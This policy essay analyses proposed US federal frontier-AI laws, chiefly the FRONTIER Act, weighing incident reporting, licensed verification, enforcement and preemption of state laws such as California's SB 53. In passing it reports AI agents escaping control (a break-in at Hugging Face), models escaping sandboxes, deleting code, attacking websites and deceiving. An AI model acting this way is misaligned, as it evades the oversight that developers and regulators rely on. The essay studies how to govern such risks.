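The chemical industry's experience suggests which risks companies will handle on their own. In 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, American chemical companies started a voluntary safety program called Responsible Care. In two 2013 papers, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared plants whose owners joined with similar plants whose owners didn't. Joining raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas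 pollution mostly harms the neighbors. An AI developer likewise has good reasons to stop a model from deleting the company's code, and weaker ones to tell the government that a model attacked a stranger's website. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the losses of control it later reported to California.

### Whether the states can do the job

Bullock argues that states can't replace the federal government because federal agencies have far more money and technical staff than any state, and only they can handle secret national security work. These agencies also need years to build expertise, so Congress should start before an emergency.

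Illinois's audit law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but gives no agency explicit power to define them for AI. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being undemanding. New York can write rules, but he doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

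A skeptic can answer that the three state laws already work as a national standard, because they share nearly the same definitions and a developer has no reason to write a separate safety framework for each state. State officials have also learned about serious incidents. California's attorney general, for example, learned about OpenAI's 80 losses of control.

The laws in these three states are good evidence against the claim that states have done nothing, but they share the same flaws because they were copied. All three define a critical safety incident so narrowly that a company doesn't have to report a stolen model if the theft hasn't yet hurt anyone. The states are good at investigating a company once they suspect it, but much weaker at testing models or noticing a danger early.

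### What the bills would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft ran to nearly 300 pages and also covered schools, jobs and research. In July they introduced a shorter House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), limited to frontier models.

Both proposals would put the Commerce Department in charge. The draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST, given it $100 million a year and made it a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would give the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would sort developers into three tiers. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a safety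 framework and a yearly audit. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization.

| Function | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | To CAISI within 15 days | To the Under Secretary within 72 hours |
| Must an incident cause harm? | No | No, if it is a theft of weights, a loss of control or certain deception |
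| Deception by a model | Not covered | Covered if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Ownership registry | None | Yes, with a penalty of $10,000 a day |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifier every six months for large developers | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed verifier at least every six months for very large ones |
| Usual maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
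| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a violation of federal AI law | No provision |
| State laws | Three-year bar on laws that specifically regulate model development | Bar on new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |

The FRONTIER Act would fix the biggest problem with incident reports. California's emergency office concluded that the Hugging Face break-in didn't have to be reported, but under the bill, a loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. If a frontier model was involved and OpenAI had learned enough by July 20 to believe that its agents had escaped, its report would have been due on July 23. The Under Secretary could also require more detail than California's short form does. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could argue that an agent it shut down after one minute was never out of control.

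Officials would also see more of what companies write. In California, a developer keeps the unredacted version of its framework, while the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to send that version to the Under Secretary.

The bill would do much less to reveal unreleased models. Like the New York registry, its registry would list companies, not models. Developers would file quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but they wouldn't have to name each model, announce a planned training run or report a computing cluster. The 2023 order required more disclosure on all of these points.

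Two other bills deal mainly with testing. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they joined a Department of Energy testing program. The department could ask for a model's code, training data and weights, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Senator Mark Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board and required access to models 45 days before release. Either bill would guarantee the government pre-release access to models, which CAISI now gets only by agreement. Neither focuses on what happens after release, so incident reporting would still need a separate law.

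Sen. Marsha Blackburn's broader proposal would send frontier developers' reports to the Department of Homeland Security and displace state rules on catastrophic risk.

### Whether the cost would be acceptable

The companies with the heaviest duties could afford the paperwork. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year. If audits and verification cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.6% of that spending. Delay could cost much more, as the fall in the mines' productivity suggests. The bill limits delay by letting companies release models without permission unless the Commerce Department has issued an emergency order.

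Companies might also comply with a mandate without revealing much. Bullock points out that xAI satisfies California's law with a minimal framework that describes its safety practices in general terms. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. This would work if the Under Secretary wanted demanding rules, but Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

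Another worry is that hackers or spies could steal what the government collected. In 2015, officials discovered that hackers had stolen background-check files on about 21.5 million people from the federal personnel office. A collection of reports on how models escape their sandboxes would also attract spies. The FRONTIER Act restricts incident reports to staff who need to see them, and lets companies make auditors review sensitive material on company premises. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill carries a greater risk, because the Department of Energy could end up holding the weights of every leading model.

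The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are flawed. The Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws, and the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. As training methods improve, capable models will fall below the threshold, and the Under Secretary could not bring them back under the law. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but wants the threshold to move in both directions and the law to also cover models that score high enough on tests of dangerous abilities. He also objects that the top tier requires both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory could spend $12 billion before selling anything and face only the basic duties.

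The last objection is that official approval could create false confidence. Verifiers would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. If it is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. No one can tell from public evidence about Claude Mythos 5.2 which of those probabilities is closer to the truth. Verifiers would see much more evidence than the public does, but they might still have to guess the probability.

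Verifiers would also have a reason to please the developers who hire them. A developer may well want a lenient verifier, even if, as King expects, competition rewards good ones because no developer wants one that is slow or incompetent. The FRONTIER Act lets companies choose their own verifier, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The Act also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its license, so the system would depend on an Under Secretary willing to revoke one.

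A verifier's bad report might not change much either. The developer would have 14 days to explain in writing what it had done or intended to do in response. The bill doesn't clearly require it to fix the problem, although the Under Secretary could write rules on when it must. But if the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

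The fourth claim is therefore much stronger for incident reports than for verification. A 72-hour notice takes little effort, is hard to reduce to a formality, and would be immediately useful to officials. Licensed verification is worth trying, but nobody has yet done it for frontier models.

### Preemption, the price of a deal

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Many Republicans and technology companies want it in return for accepting federal duties, which makes it the main bargaining point in Congress.

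Supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws first tried to get it without offering much in return. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Negotiators cut the ban to five years, but the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A later attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed.

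Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court on grounds such as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce (FGS Global, *AI Policy Newsletter*, 2025). The administration also threatened to withhold federal money from states and pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah to drop their bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

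An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge. That may be hard if its main complaint is that California's rules affect companies elsewhere. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states. xAI filed the suit that stopped Colorado's first AI law. California's SB 53 is still in force almost a year after the order.

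The June draft would create federal duties and, in exchange, bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would exempt both general laws and rules on how people use AI after release. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the ban could displace all three state frontier laws.

Bullock thought the draft would displace much more. He called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but "net-negative as written". Courts have often looked at what a state law does rather than its wording. The Supreme Court, for example, struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a rule about chatbots for children might count as a rule about development if companies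 could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock expected the draft to displace California's AB 2013, Colorado's new law on automated decisions, and a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

Bullock worried even more about the draft's effect on future state laws. States have passed AI safety laws far more easily than Congress has, and models will probably be more dangerous in 2028 than they were in 2026. The draft could have left the country with a framework written for 2026 and stopped the states from improving on it. But Bullock said he would accept Congress displacing state laws on transparency, incidents and audits if it replaced them one for one with strong federal laws.

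Supporters of a single national rule argue that conflicting state requirements could force a company to make different products for different states, or to leave some states. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, fears that a patchwork of laws would disrupt innovation at a critical time. Andy Jung of TechFreedom adds that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because more states will have laws to defend. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contends that states shouldn't regulate large frontier models beyond their borders.

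The three current frontier laws barely conflict. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in all of them. The argument about conflicting state laws is stronger as a warning about the future, when a dozen states might each require a different audit. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), opponents think experimentation matters more than uniformity because AI changes so quickly. The FRONTIER Act is evidence for their view, since its ownership registry comes from New York and some of its audit language comes from Illinois. If Congress had blocked state laws in 2025, it would have had fewer tested ideas to copy.

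More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's preemption clause, and King reports that the sponsors narrowed the clause in response. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own agencies. Bullock then called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

It is still unclear whether the new clause would override existing state laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes it as prohibiting "new" state obligations, which suggests that existing laws would survive, but also names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. If "new" means passed after the federal law, SB 53 would stay in force, but California couldn't adopt the outside evaluators that AB 1 proposes. If the clause covers existing laws too, companies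 would have only the federal duties.

### How a federal law could widen the gaps

A federal law that displaced the state laws could leave developers with no duties for a period. Suppose Trump signed the FRONTIER Act on March 1, 2027, and courts decided that it displaced SB 53 immediately. The Under Secretary would have until August 28 to set up a way to report incidents, and developers wouldn't need a federal safety framework until March 2028. If a company lost control of a model in June 2027, there might be no federal system for reporting it, and the company would have no duty to tell California. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that keeps the state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

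Weak enforcement would do more lasting damage. Suppose California alone would catch 20% of violations and a well-run federal office would catch 40%. If the two worked independently, the chance that at least one of them caught a given violation would be:

1 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 52%

Suppose, using invented numbers, that federal law displaced California's and the federal office had a 40% chance of catching a violation. If a later administration cut the office's staff, that chance might fall to 5%, whereas it would be 24% if California still enforced its own law. A second enforcer is therefore most valuable when the first does little. The White House has already replaced one president's AI policy with another's in a single day.

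The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive companies' reports and sue for the federal penalties, so California could enforce the law even if the federal government didn't. This safeguard is partial, because states would opt in under rules written by the Under Secretary, who might be able to keep them out by never writing the rules. And if the US attorney general sued a company first, states couldn't sue over the same violations while that case was pending, so a slow federal case could delay a stronger state one for years.

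The bill could also narrow the government's powers. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Companies would get a hearing and a chance to appeal, which Anthropic lacked in June. Officials might not be able to act as quickly as they did then under export controls, but a court would have to decide how broadly the clause limiting them to emergency orders applies.

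A safer bargain would let states exceed the federal requirements, as they can in many areas of environmental law. Companies would object that this brings back a patchwork of state laws. If Congress insisted on preemption, it could make the bar on state laws depend on federal action, for example by lifting the bar automatically if the Under Secretary missed the deadline for minimum standards.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

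None of these proposals has become law. The Great American AI Act never went beyond a draft. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. House leaders sent it to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. The AI Risk Evaluation Act has not passed either chamber. Opponents blocked Warner's bill on September 29, the day Trump and the six companies signed the Accord.

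The Hugging Face break-in made some lawmakers more impatient. On September 16, ten House members from both parties asked House leaders to act on "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). A day later, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

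Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3 expires, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Preemption may be harder to trade in the new Congress. Democrats have generally been more protective of state AI laws, but some Republicans also oppose preemption. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to Trump's 2025 order, according to FGS Global. The June draft as a whole also drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A bill without preemption would appeal much less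 to the companies and Republicans who want a single rule. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and this one would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
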